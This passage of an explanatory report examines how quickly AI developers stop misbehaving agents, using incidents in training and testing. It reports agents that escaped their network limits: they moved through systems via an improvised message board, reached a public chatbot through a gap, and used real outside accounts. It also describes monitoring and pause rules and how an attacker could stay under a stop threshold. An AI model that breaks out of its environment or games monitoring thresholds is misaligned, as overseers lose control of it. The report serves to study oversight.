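Some of the clearest public figures on stopping times come from training and testing. OpenAI introduced its current time limits after the Hugging Face break-in. The company learned of the break-in only a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert before the break-in, on June 27, and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. A month before the alert, another team had seen an agent use the message board and found agents on the internet without permission.

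The June alert strongly supports stopping agents that are already outside their permitted boundaries and investigating afterward, though a warning is easier to recognize after the damage is done.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a policy that partly follows that rule. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces worrying activity. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. But the agents keep running while people investigate. The policy also doesn't limit how long an action can go undetected, which was the main problem in July.

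OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. The company requires it for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. Previously, OpenAI concentrated monitoring on the runs it considered most dangerous and left out some others that used tools.

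OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28, once new security requirements were in place. These requirements were conditions for resuming training and don't limit how much real work a released model may handle.

Mint reports that on September 20 an agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The alert came after 15 minutes, well within the target. The training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The rule would have required a pause within 30 minutes of the alert unless staff had cleared it. The article doesn't explain the delay. OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had further safeguards.

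On July 28, security monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, detected unusual data transfers during a test of an OpenAI model. The model had used real outside accounts and services to attack a simulated network. OpenAI reports that AISI stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

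At the refund shop's illustrative rate, the canary would admit about 104 more tasks, over half its cap, during a delay of two and a half hours. The shop can avoid most of those tasks with an automatic stop, but OpenAI's staff had to decide whether an agent had broken out of its environment, which takes more judgment than matching a payment to an approval.

### Which numbers do developers publish?

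OpenAI's posts about GPT-4o, the long-running model and Astra don't state a maximum number of users, tasks or dollars for a trial, and neither does Anthropic's post about Fable 5. The available figures are general advice, such as Google's starting point of 0.1% of traffic for web services or Commey's 5–10% for a changed prompt, and neither of these caps total exposure.

AI developers have published only part of their automatic stop rules. OpenAI describes a monitor that halts individual tasks and a deadline for people to pause training, but none of these posts gives a threshold at which software stops assigning new work to a model version. Web companies have been more open. IMVU's automatic withdrawal of bad releases was public knowledge by 2014, and Google has described how its rollout tools respond to a failed canary.

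The published stopping times are 24 hours for the GPT-4o rollback, 15 minutes and two and a half hours for the September training run, and one hour for AISI. None of these is the interval that matters most in a canary, which runs from the first violation to the last task that any router sends to the candidate.

Companies may well have such limits and keep them private. Secrecy makes sense for some thresholds, because an attacker who knew that 11 blocked attempts in 200 tasks would stop a release could stay at 10 to avoid the stop or cause 11 to trigger it. This reason is weaker for a cap on total tasks or the results of a stop drill, which would help an attacker much less.
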